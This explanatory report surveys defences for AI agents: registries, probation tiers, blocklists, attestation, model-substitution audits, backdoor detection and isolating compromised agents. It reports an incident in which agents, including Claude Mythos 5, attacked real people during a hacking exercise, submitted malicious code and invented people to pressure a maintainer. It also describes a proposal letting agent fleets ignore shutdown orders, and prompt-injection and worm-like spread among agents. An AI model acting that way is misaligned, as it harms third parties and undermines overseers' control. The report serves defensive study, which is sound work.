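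A cheat can also buy an identity that already has a good reputation. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings are attached to the agent's number, so the new owner keeps them. The transfer clears the old payment address, so a careful service can notice that something has changed. Drake's system has no formal way to transfer an identity, but whoever holds the device can sign as the agent. An honest operator who is leaving the business could sell a laptop along with the agent's clean record, and services would see no change.

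In the marketplace example, a trusted identity is worth up to 200 to a cheat, and an operator who no longer needs it may sell it for much less. A marketplace can reduce that value by limiting how much trust any record earns. *AgentValve* (2026) criticises global reputation scores because they put no limit on the money at risk when an agent relies on them. In its design, honest agents extend limited amounts of trust, and an attacker can't increase the total by creating more identities. If three honest agents have each extended $20 to the attacker's group, they can lose at most $60 in total, whether the group has five members or 5,000.

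### Waiting out a probation

Some communities make new agents wait because time is harder to fake than a rating. Mycel Network's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* describes a network of 13 agents that publish research notes and cite one another. During the network's first 60 days, an agent that had completed a week's probation had the same standing as one that had contributed for two months. The network then introduced six tiers.

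Visitors can only read. Probation lasts at least 14 days, during which an agent can publish at a limited rate. To leave probation, an agent also needs at least five published notes, two of them cited by established agents, and a human known as the gardener has to verify who operates it. A member can propose changes to the network's rules after 30 days and to its infrastructure after 60. The founding agents keep the highest tier. Agents in the upper tiers that stay inactive for 90 days face demotion and have to produce new work to return.

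The Mycel network tries to guard against patient attackers. Its example is the backdoor in xz utils, a widely used set of compression tools, which somebody planted after about three years of genuine contributions. An agent could build up a similar record much faster, so Mycel lets agents work at full speed but deliberately slows decisions about trust.

However, a cheat who uses software agents loses very little by waiting. If each period of probation costs the cheat 0.05 instead of 5, then 40 periods cost 2, and a fraud worth 200 is still extremely profitable. The cheat can also register a new identity every period. After the first 40 periods, one identity will complete its probation each period, so the wait delays only the first fraud. An honest business that needs its agent today loses the use of it for all 40 periods.

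A probation therefore has to require more from a cheat than waiting. A marketplace could require a series of small orders that customers pay for and do not dispute, much as Valve's Trust Factor counts years of ordinary play. Mycel relies on the gardener's judgment, and concedes that patient adversaries can game the time limits and that a single gardener is a bottleneck.

One reviewer can get to know 13 agents, but BNB Smart Chain's ERC-8004 registry had more than 6,000 new registrations on its busiest day, according to Xiong and colleagues. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken at least 125 people working eight hours. Mycel shows that a small group can run timed tiers, but not that the tiers keep attackers out. It has not reported how many attacks they have stopped, and some of its restrictions depend on the agents' cooperation because the software does not enforce them.

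### One blocklist for every service

Drake's registry never revokes an identity, even after fraud. The May version compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". Each service therefore has to find out for itself which agents to refuse, or rely on somebody else's list.

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) would give that job to a network of regional authorities. It is also an individual Internet-Draft, and the January version was due to expire on 30 July 2026. It sorts agents into tiers by how dangerous they could be. Chatbots are in the lowest tier and report to an authority once a day. Trading bots need certified hardware and report every five minutes, while agents that run critical infrastructure report continuously and wait for approval before critical actions. Agents also have to pass adversarial tests before they may use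 the internet, run arbitrary code or modify themselves.

The authorities would publish a "quarantine list" every 15 minutes, which despite its name would exclude agents from almost everything at once. An agent could end up on the list by failing certification, breaking the rules repeatedly or running a control program that somebody had tampered with. Cloud companies would refuse to serve the agent, internet providers would filter its traffic, and its operator could face fines.

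A shared list can prevent a lot of harm. If a fraudulent agent takes 50 units from each of 20 services before they catch it, the total loss is 1,000. If the first service uses the list to warn the others in time, the loss is 50.

Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose each of the 20 services wrongly flags 1% of harmless agents, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to put an agent on the shared list, about 18% of harmless agents end up on it, or 177 of the marketplace's 970. If the list requires flags from two services, the share falls to about 1.7%, or 16 agents. The second rule lets a fraudster rob at least one more service, but that seems worthwhile to spare 161 honest operators. The two-flag rule works less well if the services all use the same detection software, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

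AIGA's list would come from the authorities, not from the services' flags, so its accuracy would depend on theirs. Aylward reports no trial that could measure how accurate they would be. Enforcement could add errors because internet providers filter by network address. Agents on a cloud platform may share an address with other customers or move to a new one within minutes, so a filter could miss the intended agent and block another customer.

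Anyone who could manipulate the list could also use it to harm others. If authorities considered ratings like those on ERC-8004, a business could spend a few cents to try to get a competitor's agent blocked across the internet.

### Who controls the registry and corrects its mistakes

Friedman and Resnick pointed out that the issuer of irreplaceable identifiers has to be a monopolist, or at least share its records with rivals, because otherwise a cheater could get a second identifier from a competitor. They suggested auctioning the role under a contract that fixes the price and turnaround time and requires regular audits.

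Drake's registry has a single operator for the same reason. To limit the operator's power, Drake lets agents switch registrars without the old registrar's consent, unless they have chosen a lock that requires it. It also requires backups that a successor could use to take over. A governance authority would supervise the system, but it doesn't exist yet, and an interim operator would run the registry until it does. The authority would also decide which chip makers to accept. If it stopped trusting one after a security failure, every agent that relied on that maker's chips would immediately lose its tier, regardless of how well it had behaved.

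AIGA's authorities would have more power, since cloud and internet providers would act on their decisions. Aylward includes a check on them for the two most dangerous tiers. If more than about 75% of the agents in a fleet judge a shutdown order abnormal, such as one that would close a hospital, they ignore it, restrict themselves and alert human reviewers. This could help if somebody hacked an authority, but it could also let a fleet refuse a justified order if all its agents had the same fault.

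The schemes differ widely in what they offer somebody who has suffered from a mistake.

| Scheme | Possible mistake | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drake's registry | A registrar ties a chip to the wrong key | The chip stays reserved for good, though the registrar may lose its accreditation |
| Drake's registry | An agent's chosen name infringes a trademark | The registry retires the name permanently, and the agent keeps its identity |
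| ERC-8004 | Somebody posts a false rating | Anyone can post a reply, but only the reviewer can withdraw the rating |
| Mycel Network | An agent loses its tier | The agent can earn promotion again through new work |
| AIGA | An authority lists a harmless agent | The operator can appeal to an independent review board, with a faster route for emergencies |

Only AIGA has a formal appeal against a block, and it is also where an appeal is most needed. But AIGA sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the authority to disclose its evidence or ease the block during the appeal. An operator whose agent earns $500 a day would lose $5,000 during a ten-day appeal, even if the board then agreed that the listing was wrong.

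That loss would be smaller if the agent kept low-risk rights during an appeal, such as reading public pages and finishing orders that customers have already approved. Listings could also lapse after a few weeks unless the authority renewed them with fresh evidence. A cheating agent might then regain access by waiting, so returning agents should start with the same limits as new ones.

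## Checking which model and instructions an agent runs

A registry can show that an agent has used the same identity for a year, but the agent's operator may have replaced the model or rewritten the instructions yesterday. To guard against such changes, a service needs evidence of what the agent runs now. It can compare the agent with an approved version, try to recognise the model from its answers, or monitor what the agent does without identifying the model.

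### Five layers of checks

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, measured how much comparing an agent with an approved version adds to other security checks. Their design has five layers.

The identity layer rejects any request without a valid signature from the agent's private key. The trust layer checks that the agent's certificate comes from an authority that belongs to the federation and certifies only its own organisation's agents. The attestation layer compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions. The policy layer examines each database read and write. It stops one organisation from changing another's records, prevents any transaction from being processed twice, and limits reads of financial aid records to one at a time. The accountability layer blocks nothing, but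 it keeps a signed log and flags requests that combine private data from two offices.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations that resemble universities, each with five agents handling admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts. The attack trials used two of these organisations. The researchers wrote 14 attack cases, phrased each in five ways, and ran every version three times on each of five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), giving 75 trials for most cases. Five AI judges read each trial and voted on whether a check or the model's own refusal had stopped the attack.

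| Attack | Layer aimed at it | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Impersonator with a certificate that fails verification | Trust | 53% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate from another organisation's authority | Trust | 75% | 100% |
| Harmful content from a compromised partner | Trust | 37% | 100% |
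| Replaced model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned web search tool | Attestation | 79% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Resubmitted transaction | Policy | 15% | 75% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | Policy | 15% | 71% |
| Bulk export by a staff member | Policy, in part | 96% | 81% |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | None | 44% | 67% |
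| Instructions hidden in data | None | 51% | 52% |
| Private data combined from two offices | None, only flagged | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 cases, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no defences to 49% with identity checks, 61% with trust checks added, 76% with attestation and 84% with the policy rules.

The overall figure weights every attack equally, but real attackers would use some more often than others. The share of prompt injections stopped, in which somebody hides instructions in data the agent reads, stayed near 52% because no layer addresses them. Resistance varied by model, with two of the five never resisting the injection and another resisting in 93% of trials. If nine in ten attacks on a service were prompt injections and the tenth replaced the model, all the layers together would raise the share of attacks stopped only from about 46% to 57%.

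Harmless tasks succeeded in 91% of trials without the checks and 92% with them, and the checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond per request. But because approved agents carried out all these tasks, the experiment didn't measure how often attestation refuses harmless agents that have changed. Such refusals would probably make up most of its false positives.

### A swapped model that did its job

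Nothing stopped a replaced model until Nguyen and Husain added attestation, which stopped it in every trial. The replacement was always GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model that in their words "simply does its job", and it went on handling the registrar's requests. The check stopped a deviation from the approved setup, though the new model had done nothing harmful. The overall score rose by 41 percentage points, and about 7 of those came from this case.

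An organisation may still have good reasons to stop such a swap. An older model may be easier to fool, and its vendor may have no contract covering students' records. But a marketplace trying to prevent fraud gains nothing by refusing a different model that places the same honest order for phones.

The altered system prompt was closer to real harm because someone had added a hidden directive to it. The models refused to follow the directive in 27% of trials, and attestation stopped them in the rest.

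The perfect scores follow from how the simulation worked. All the agents and checks ran in one process, so the checking program could look up which model was running instead of relying on a report. It checked only the agent that first received a request, not those further along the chain, and it did so only once. In the software that Nguyen and Husain have released, the calling agent's host reports the agent's model, tools and prompt. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify this report, just as a compromised laptop could falsify its report on itself to a company network. They did not test the released software in their trials.

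The five models were also small or old by late 2026. Newer ones may refuse more of these attacks without the layers, in which case the layers would add less. Four of the five judges were models also used as test agents. For the expired certificate, the certificate from the wrong authority and the altered prompt, the researchers ran trials only with no defences and with the layer that stops the attack, and inferred the other results. Without those three cases, the overall rise is from 40% to 80%. Scores moved by 10 to 25 points even for attacks that no layer addressed, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

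### Why an exact match is all or nothing

ATI stores the approved prompt as a hash, a short code computed from the text. A registry could do the same for a model's weights. Changing one weight out of 27 billion produces a completely different hash, and comparing the two hashes does not show how much has changed or why. As with the repaired motherboard firmware, an update that fixes a weakness fails the check just as sabotage does.

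Suppose 200 of the marketplace's known agents receive new weights in a month, and one of these updates is malicious. All 200 fail the check, so only 0.5% of the failures are malicious. In the marketplace example, full admission was the best response when fewer than about 1.2% of agents were malicious, so a mismatch alone would not justify even a restricted tier.

If developers had registered 190 of the 199 harmless updates in advance, only ten mismatches would be unexplained, one of them malicious. With a 10% chance that each of these mismatches is malicious, quarantine would be the best response. A hash check becomes more useful as honest developers register more of their updates. Whoever keeps the list also has to test the updates, or at least know who submitted them, because a matching hash proves only that the file is the one on the list.

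Many operators can't supply a hash of the weights because they rent a model from a provider, choose it by name, and never see the weights.

### Recognising a model from its answers

An operator who rents a model can't be sure of getting the one advertised. A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that providers may unknowingly fine-tune a model in harmful ways or give it a system prompt that weakens its safeguards. An honest operator may therefore vouch for a model that its agent is not using.

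Researchers have tried to detect such changes from the text a model returns. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the available tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that those relying on text alone had trouble with subtle changes. One difficulty, according to Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *API-TAIL*, is that honest providers also differ in how random they make the answers, how strongly they discourage repetition, and whether they add system prompts of their own. A good test has to allow for these differences and still detect a different model.

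In the test, an auditor sends the provider 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word) in the replies. The less likely a token was, the higher its surprisal. For each token, the auditor takes the surprisal and subtracts the average surprisal expected from the model at that point. A reply's score is *z* = *S*/√*V*, where *S* is the sum of these differences and *V* is the sum of their variances.

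If a provider makes its answers more random, the scores of all 200 replies rise together, so the auditor first adjusts for any shift in the whole batch. Replies from another model tend to remain surprising after the adjustment. The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest setups normally produce.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, that they had classed as honest. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit, and below 1% on 23 of the endpoints. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never caught the main substitutes at that rate. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same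 model. When the developer's own platform served it with long replies, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even if it wrote a quarter of the replies.

A false alarm becomes more likely if a service repeats the audit. The honest endpoint with the 6.9% rate would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent audits. If the service blocked an endpoint only after two failures in a row, the chance of a wrongful block from any given pair of audits would fall to about 0.5%.

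The test also reacts to differences that have little to do with danger. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Since operators normally write their own instructions for an agent, *API-TAIL* could easily mistake an honest agent for a substituted model. Yet all eight endpoints that served heavily compressed weights nearly always passed on short replies, although Kaya found that strong compression can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

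### Noticing any change at all

An auditor can check whether a model has changed since last month without access to its weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses very short prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally begins its answer to the same prompt with the same word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then begins with only one of them.

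The auditor finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later asks each one three more times. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that picks each word half the time will give three identical answers in a quarter of cases. The chance that it does so on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000. The actual method averages the shift in answers across the prompts instead of requiring identical answers on all five.

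On nine small open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After a single step of fine-tuning, the figure was 87%. The best competing test that also used only text reached 61% at a similar cost. Testing a model every hour would cost about $2 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirms that it had replaced the advertised model with a different one. The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search, the researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints, and on two others the provider hid the start of the model's output.

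The altered models in the laboratory test came from TinyChange, a benchmark introduced in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Its developers altered the models by fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. None of these changes was sabotage, so a high score means that a detector notices harmless changes, but it is no evidence that the detector can distinguish them from dangerous ones.

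Fingerprinting methods are meant to identify which known model is answering. Chauvin and colleagues explain that these methods are often designed to ignore small variations. That helps a customer who suspects that a cheap model has replaced an expensive one. It is less useful for safety, because the fingerprint may also match a copy fine-tuned to remove the model's safeguards.

### Telling sabotage from an update

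*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests whether a reviewer can tell harmful updates from harmless ones. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers gave a language model a one-page summary of how an update had changed another model's weights. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 updates that contained a backdoor and 2.2% of those that didn't.

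These results apply to full fine-tuning of a small model and to one kind of backdoor, which the researchers had in mind when designing the method. The reviewer failed to detect a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that many developers use for lightweight fine-tuning. It also missed most other kinds of hidden rule, and the researchers could not show that it did better than a simple script.

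Suppose a model-sharing site receives 10,000 updates and 1% of them contain this kind of backdoor. At the reported rates, the reviewer flags 85 of the 100 backdoored updates and 218 of the 9,900 others, so about 28% of the flagged updates are dangerous. In the marketplace example, that share would be high enough for exclusion, but excluding every flagged update would also punish 218 honest developers. The site would do better to hold the 303 flagged updates and test them more thoroughly, which takes far less work than testing all 10,000 that way.

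The reviewer needs the model's weights from before and after the update. A model-sharing site has both sets, and a registry could ask for them, but a shop dealing with someone else's agent has neither set.

Cai and colleagues consider a different source of evidence, trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor that can run a program out of reach of the machine's owner. The hardware can measure the model it has loaded and sign the result, so a service would no longer depend on a report written by a host that may be compromised. They describe this as a route to provable model integrity, but with trade-offs between security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt it.

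The match itself involves no statistical guesswork, so errors would come from insecure hardware or an outdated list of approved models.

### What an agent's messages reveal

The marketplace sees very little of an agent's writing. An agent might search for phones, ask two questions about delivery and place an order. Mei and colleagues' test needs 200 replies to prompts that the auditor knows, along with the weights of the model the agent is supposed to run. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs short prompts that the auditor chooses, randomness set to its minimum and the first word of each answer. For a shopping agent, the operator controls all of these. The operator may also divide one errand among several models. The marketplace can't tell from a few messages which weights produced them, and a familiar writing style is weak evidence when the agent's instructions are unknown.

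Cost is a smaller obstacle to auditing than access. One API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so auditing 1,000 endpoints would cost less than $160 in fees and take 33 to 133 hours of processor time.

Operators can run these tests much more easily, because they can send any prompts they like to the provider they pay. A company could require its suppliers to audit their model providers every month and share the results. A registry could ask for test access before it gives an agent a higher tier.

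Besides tracking failed payments and disputes, the marketplace can detect sudden changes in an agent's behaviour from its messages alone. For example, an agent that has bought one phone at a time for months may start ordering twenty. The cause could be a new model, a new prompt, a hijacking or a customer who has opened a shop. The marketplace can ask the customer to confirm the order without knowing the cause.

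### A known model that attacked strangers

Knowing for certain which model an agent runs would not show that the agent is safe. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a simulated hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

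AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the incident does not show how often the public version would do this. But AISI knew which model it was running and had chosen the configuration, so the agent would have passed a comparison with the approved version. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and finer limits on network access.

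### Comparing permissions with actions

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar controls for agents on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and processors. An agent there usually inherits all its user's access. If the user works on three projects, an agent that analyses genomes for one of them can also open the files of the other two. Instructions hidden in a data file could hijack the agent without changing its identity or its model.

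Their method, which they call behavioural attestation, gives each agent a profile of what its task requires. The profile lists the files the agent may open, the network addresses it may contact and the tools it may use. It also limits how much data the agent may send, how long it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft one from the task description. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed record once a second to a central verifier, which compares the record with the profile.

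The system's response depends on how serious the violation is. It slows the agent down for a minor violation, cuts off its access to shared storage for a moderate one, and suspends its job for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials. An agent can therefore move from full access to a restricted tier and then to exclusion within a few seconds, whereas the quarantine in Microsoft's Copilot Studio only stops the agent.

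Li and colleagues tested four attacks. Two used instructions planted in shared files or in a temporary folder shared by different users' jobs, one used a compromised tool, and one had two agents pass data between them. The system detected each attack in all three trials, typically about half a second after it began. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little data but enough to contain a password. On the same recorded traces, three conventional defences caught two of the four attacks, and a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

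The system raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. The researchers also designed both the attacks and the rules. In a separate simulation, the system detected the compromised tool only with an optional list of known attack patterns, which is off by default. Monitoring adds little overhead overall, although file reads took 28% longer in a deliberately demanding test.

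The main difficulty is writing the profile. If it allows an agent to contact an address it doesn't need, the verifier will treat a leak to that address as normal. If it leaves out a tool that the agent needs once a month, a legitimate job may stop halfway. Li and colleagues say people still have to review profiles where the stakes are high. The system also relies on the core of the operating system and the job scheduler being sound.

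Behavioural limits and exact matching respond very differently to the same events.

| Event | Match with an approved version | Limits on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer corrects a typo in the prompt | Refusal | No alarm |
| The operator installs a different model, which does the same work | Refusal | No alarm |
| A doctored file makes an unaltered agent open another project's data | No alarm | Alarm and restriction |
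| An unaltered agent does harm within its permissions | No alarm | No alarm |

A supercomputer centre can watch everything an agent does because it owns the machines. The marketplace can't see inside a customer's laptop, but it can see every action the agent takes on the marketplace's site. The cardholder's permission in Mastercard's scheme could serve as the profile. If an order exceeded that permission, the marketplace could ask the customer to confirm it. After a second violation, the marketplace could restrict the agent to browsing, and it could suspend the agent if violations continued.

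It would still miss whatever the agent does elsewhere, such as passing the customer's order history to someone else. It could also miss harm that agents do together. In the supercomputer tests, the attack that used two agents looked harmless in each agent's record. The verifier recognised it by noticing that one agent had read a file shortly after the other wrote it.

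## Whether isolating a bad agent stops harm spreading to others

The two agents in the supercomputer tests passed data through a shared file. Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any such channel, whether a file, a message or a call from one program to another. A link makes one agent's behaviour depend on another's. In the marketplace, a seller's agent might send a buyer's agent a message with a planted instruction, and the buyer's agent might repeat it to the next five sellers it contacts while still passing every check on its identity and software.

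If a bad agent only places fraudulent orders, a marketplace can end the harm by stopping that agent, but if the agent has also changed what other agents do, the harm may continue through them.

### How spread depends on contact

If each compromised agent reaches 10 others and compromises 30% of them, it creates 3 new cases on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number. One case leads to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 121 compromised agents after four rounds.

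The spread dies out if the reproduction number falls below 1. A service can achieve this by cutting contacts by more than two thirds, from 10 to 3 or fewer, or by making agents harder to influence, so that fewer than 10% of contacts succeed. Getting well below 1 further reduces the number of cases. With 3 contacts, the reproduction number is 0.9, and one case leads to an average of 10 in total before the chain ends. With 2 contacts, it is 0.6, and the average total is 2.5.

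Isolation works the same way if the service catches compromised agents before they pass anything on. To stop the spread, the service has to catch more than 67% of them if it excludes them completely, or just over 70% if it quarantines them and they keep 5% of their contacts. The spread therefore depends much more on how many agents the service catches, and how soon, than on whether it excludes them or quarantines them tightly. But if quarantined agents keep more than a third of their contacts, the spread continues even if the service catches every compromised agent.

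Some agents spread harm much more than others. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents that had plenty of time to pass on a harmful instruction never did, while the most active fifth caused 62% of the spread. Removing that fifth in the example would reduce the reproduction number from 3 to about 1.1, which is almost low enough to stop the spread. Nobody knows in advance which agents these will be, but it makes sense to check those with the most contacts first.

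Repair is less effective if it leaves the agent's weakness in place, just as a company laptop that was disinfected but not patched could catch the same worm again the same day. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects what happens when each agent contacts five others per cycle and a cleaned agent can be compromised again. Even for the most resistant model it covers, which produces about two new cases per compromised agent, cleaning 5% of compromised agents per cycle leaves about 95% of the population compromised. By the same formula, cleaning half of them per cycle would still leave about 37% compromised, and the spread would end only if operators cleaned more than two thirds per cycle. These figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that agents mix evenly.

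### Exposure inside a separate pool

A separate pool protects the agents outside it but puts the harmless agents inside it at greater risk. Suppose 30 of 1,000 agents are compromised, each agent deals with 10 others a day, and 30% of contacts with a compromised agent spread the harm. The service moves 100 suspects into a pool, of which 20 are compromised and 80 are harmless.

| Harmless agents | New cases in a day without a pool | New cases in a day with a pool |
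|---|---|---|
| 80 wrongly suspected | 7 | 37 |
| 890 never suspected | 77 | 29 |
| Total | 84 | 66 |

The pool reduces the total number of compromised agents by about a fifth, but it makes a wrongly suspected agent five times as likely to be compromised. It also doesn't stop the outbreak, because the service missed ten compromised agents. By the end of the day, 39 agents outside the pool are compromised, more than the 30 compromised at the start.

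The service would do better to also keep the suspects apart from one another, for instance by letting each deal only with the service's own agent. This would eliminate the 37 cases in the pool. The arrangement is closer to a restricted tier than to a pool, and it avoids what may have happened to laptops that shared one quarantine network. It doesn't work in a shooter game, where players need opponents, but a shopping agent doesn't need to talk to other suspects.

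### Cutting a suspect's outgoing links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, tested a one-way form of isolation. Groups of language-model agents answered questions over several rounds, and each agent read the answers of the agents linked to it. The researchers gave some agents false information or harmful instructions to pass on. After each round, a detector examined the messages and the map of links between agents, and flagged suspects. The system then deleted the suspects' outgoing links, so they could still receive messages but could no longer send them to other agents.

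The spread depended heavily on how the agents were linked. In a test with DeepSeek-V3 on common-sense questions, about 24% of agents gave wrong or harmful answers at the start, some probably through ordinary mistakes. After three rounds, the share was 55% in a chain, where each agent passes its answer to the next, and 76% in a randomly linked group. With the links cut, it was 31% in the chain and 32% in the random group. Isolation therefore reduced the spread most where agents had the most contact, as the simple model would predict.

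The researchers trained the detector on groups of eight agents and then used it, without further training, on larger ones.

| Agents in the group | Misled or malicious after three rounds, no defence | With suspects' outgoing links cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 0% |
| 35 | 27% | 3% |
| 50 | 23% | 4% |
| 65 | 51% | 12% |
| 80 | 23% | 2% |

The defence failed when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all four layouts, the share of misbehaving agents was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it. The detector was trained on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and may have transferred badly to this combination of attack and model.

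Wang and colleagues report how accurately the detector recognised attackers, but not how often it cut off harmless agents. In groups whose members had different roles, its accuracy was above 80%. A detector that was 80% accurate on both malicious and harmless agents would flag 24 of the marketplace's 30 malicious agents and 194 of its 970 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the flagged agents would be harmless. Losing a few honest members matters little in a group where every agent answers the same question, but it would matter much more in the marketplace, where each agent has a different customer.

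Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been misled by the time the detector finds an attacker. These agents can keep spreading the attacker's false claims after its links are cut. Earlier defences classed agents as either attackers or harmless, but *INFA-Guard* (2026) treats misled agents as a third group. It also uses them to help find attackers, because a misled agent probably has an attacker among its neighbours. A marketplace that has just isolated an agent could do something similar by checking every agent that recently dealt with it.

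### How long detection takes

*DART* (2026) describes a system that keeps a reputation for each agent in a group and isolates those that misbehave. The test group had 19 honest agents and 3 malicious ones. The malicious agents behaved well for the first 30 rounds to build trust, then began to attack. One of them spoiled every task it received. The system isolated all three malicious agents and none of the honest ones. Because the test had only 19 honest agents, the true rate of wrongful isolation could still be as high as about 15%.

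One attacker stayed in the group until round 41, 11 rounds after it turned malicious. If such an agent made one new contact per round and affected 30% of its contacts, it would affect more than three others before the system isolated it. The system would have to isolate it within three rounds to keep that number below one. Reputation falls slowly by design, because a system that isolated agents after one bad result would also isolate honest agents that had made a mistake. This makes reputation a poor defence against harm that spreads quickly.

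### Checking messages instead of cutting off the sender

A team can also keep a faulty agent and correct what it produces. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams of two to five agents. The teams wrote code, solved mathematical problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent assigns work or judges the others' answers. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where all members talk to each other, and by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. Some of the gap may come from the choice of teams, because one linear and one flat team did only coding, the task on which performance fell most. A faulty agent also did more damage when it gave the instructions. In one two-agent team, the coding score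 was 25.3 when the directing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the coding agent was.

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they told every member that it could challenge the messages it received. In the other, they added an inspector, an extra agent that read all messages and corrected errors. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems solved by a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

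| | No checks | Members challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with altered instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the team recovered 96% of what it had lost to a coder with altered instructions. The checks barely reduced accuracy in a team with no altered agents, although an inspector that reads every message adds to computing costs.

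Removing the coder would have been a bad idea in this team because it was the only member assigned to write code. Checking an agent's work is an attractive alternative to removal when the agent is hard to replace and somebody can test what it produces. An inspector can run tests on a program but has less evidence for judging an agent's recommendation of one phone over another. Checkers can also be misled. In all six teams, a code comment that falsely described a bug as fixed could lead other agents to accept the faulty code. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models may be better at noticing such false comments.

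Two recent designs go further than isolation and repair the agent. *PropGuard* (2026) traces a harmful message back to the agent where it entered, cleans that agent's memory or other contaminated material, and reruns the later steps. The design in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) checks the numbers inside an agent's model for signs of trouble while the agent works, and steers a flagged agent towards a normal answer. Both designs keep the agent's contribution, but they need access to its memory or model, so they suit a company's own agents and not a stranger's.

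None of these experiments compared isolating an agent with removing it. In a closed group, the two should have much the same effect on the spread, since the agent can't reach the others in either case. They would differ in what work an isolated agent can still do, what defenders can learn by watching it, and how quickly an expelled operator comes back.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. People are only supposed to watch. Almost any agent could join. Agents registered with an API key and could choose whether to link to a human operator, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

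Moltbook therefore had little information about who was behind its members. The security company Wiz examined the site within days of its opening. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but records of only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short program because the site didn't limit the rate of registration. Moltbook also couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, so the 1.5 million was not a reliable count of AI agents.

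The most serious problem was Moltbook's open database, not any agent's conduct. Anyone could read every agent's access keys, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. They could also act as any agent and edit any post. Wiz contacted Moltbook's founder on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed the last gap a little over three hours later. Wiz doesn't report that anyone had used the access to spread harmful instructions.

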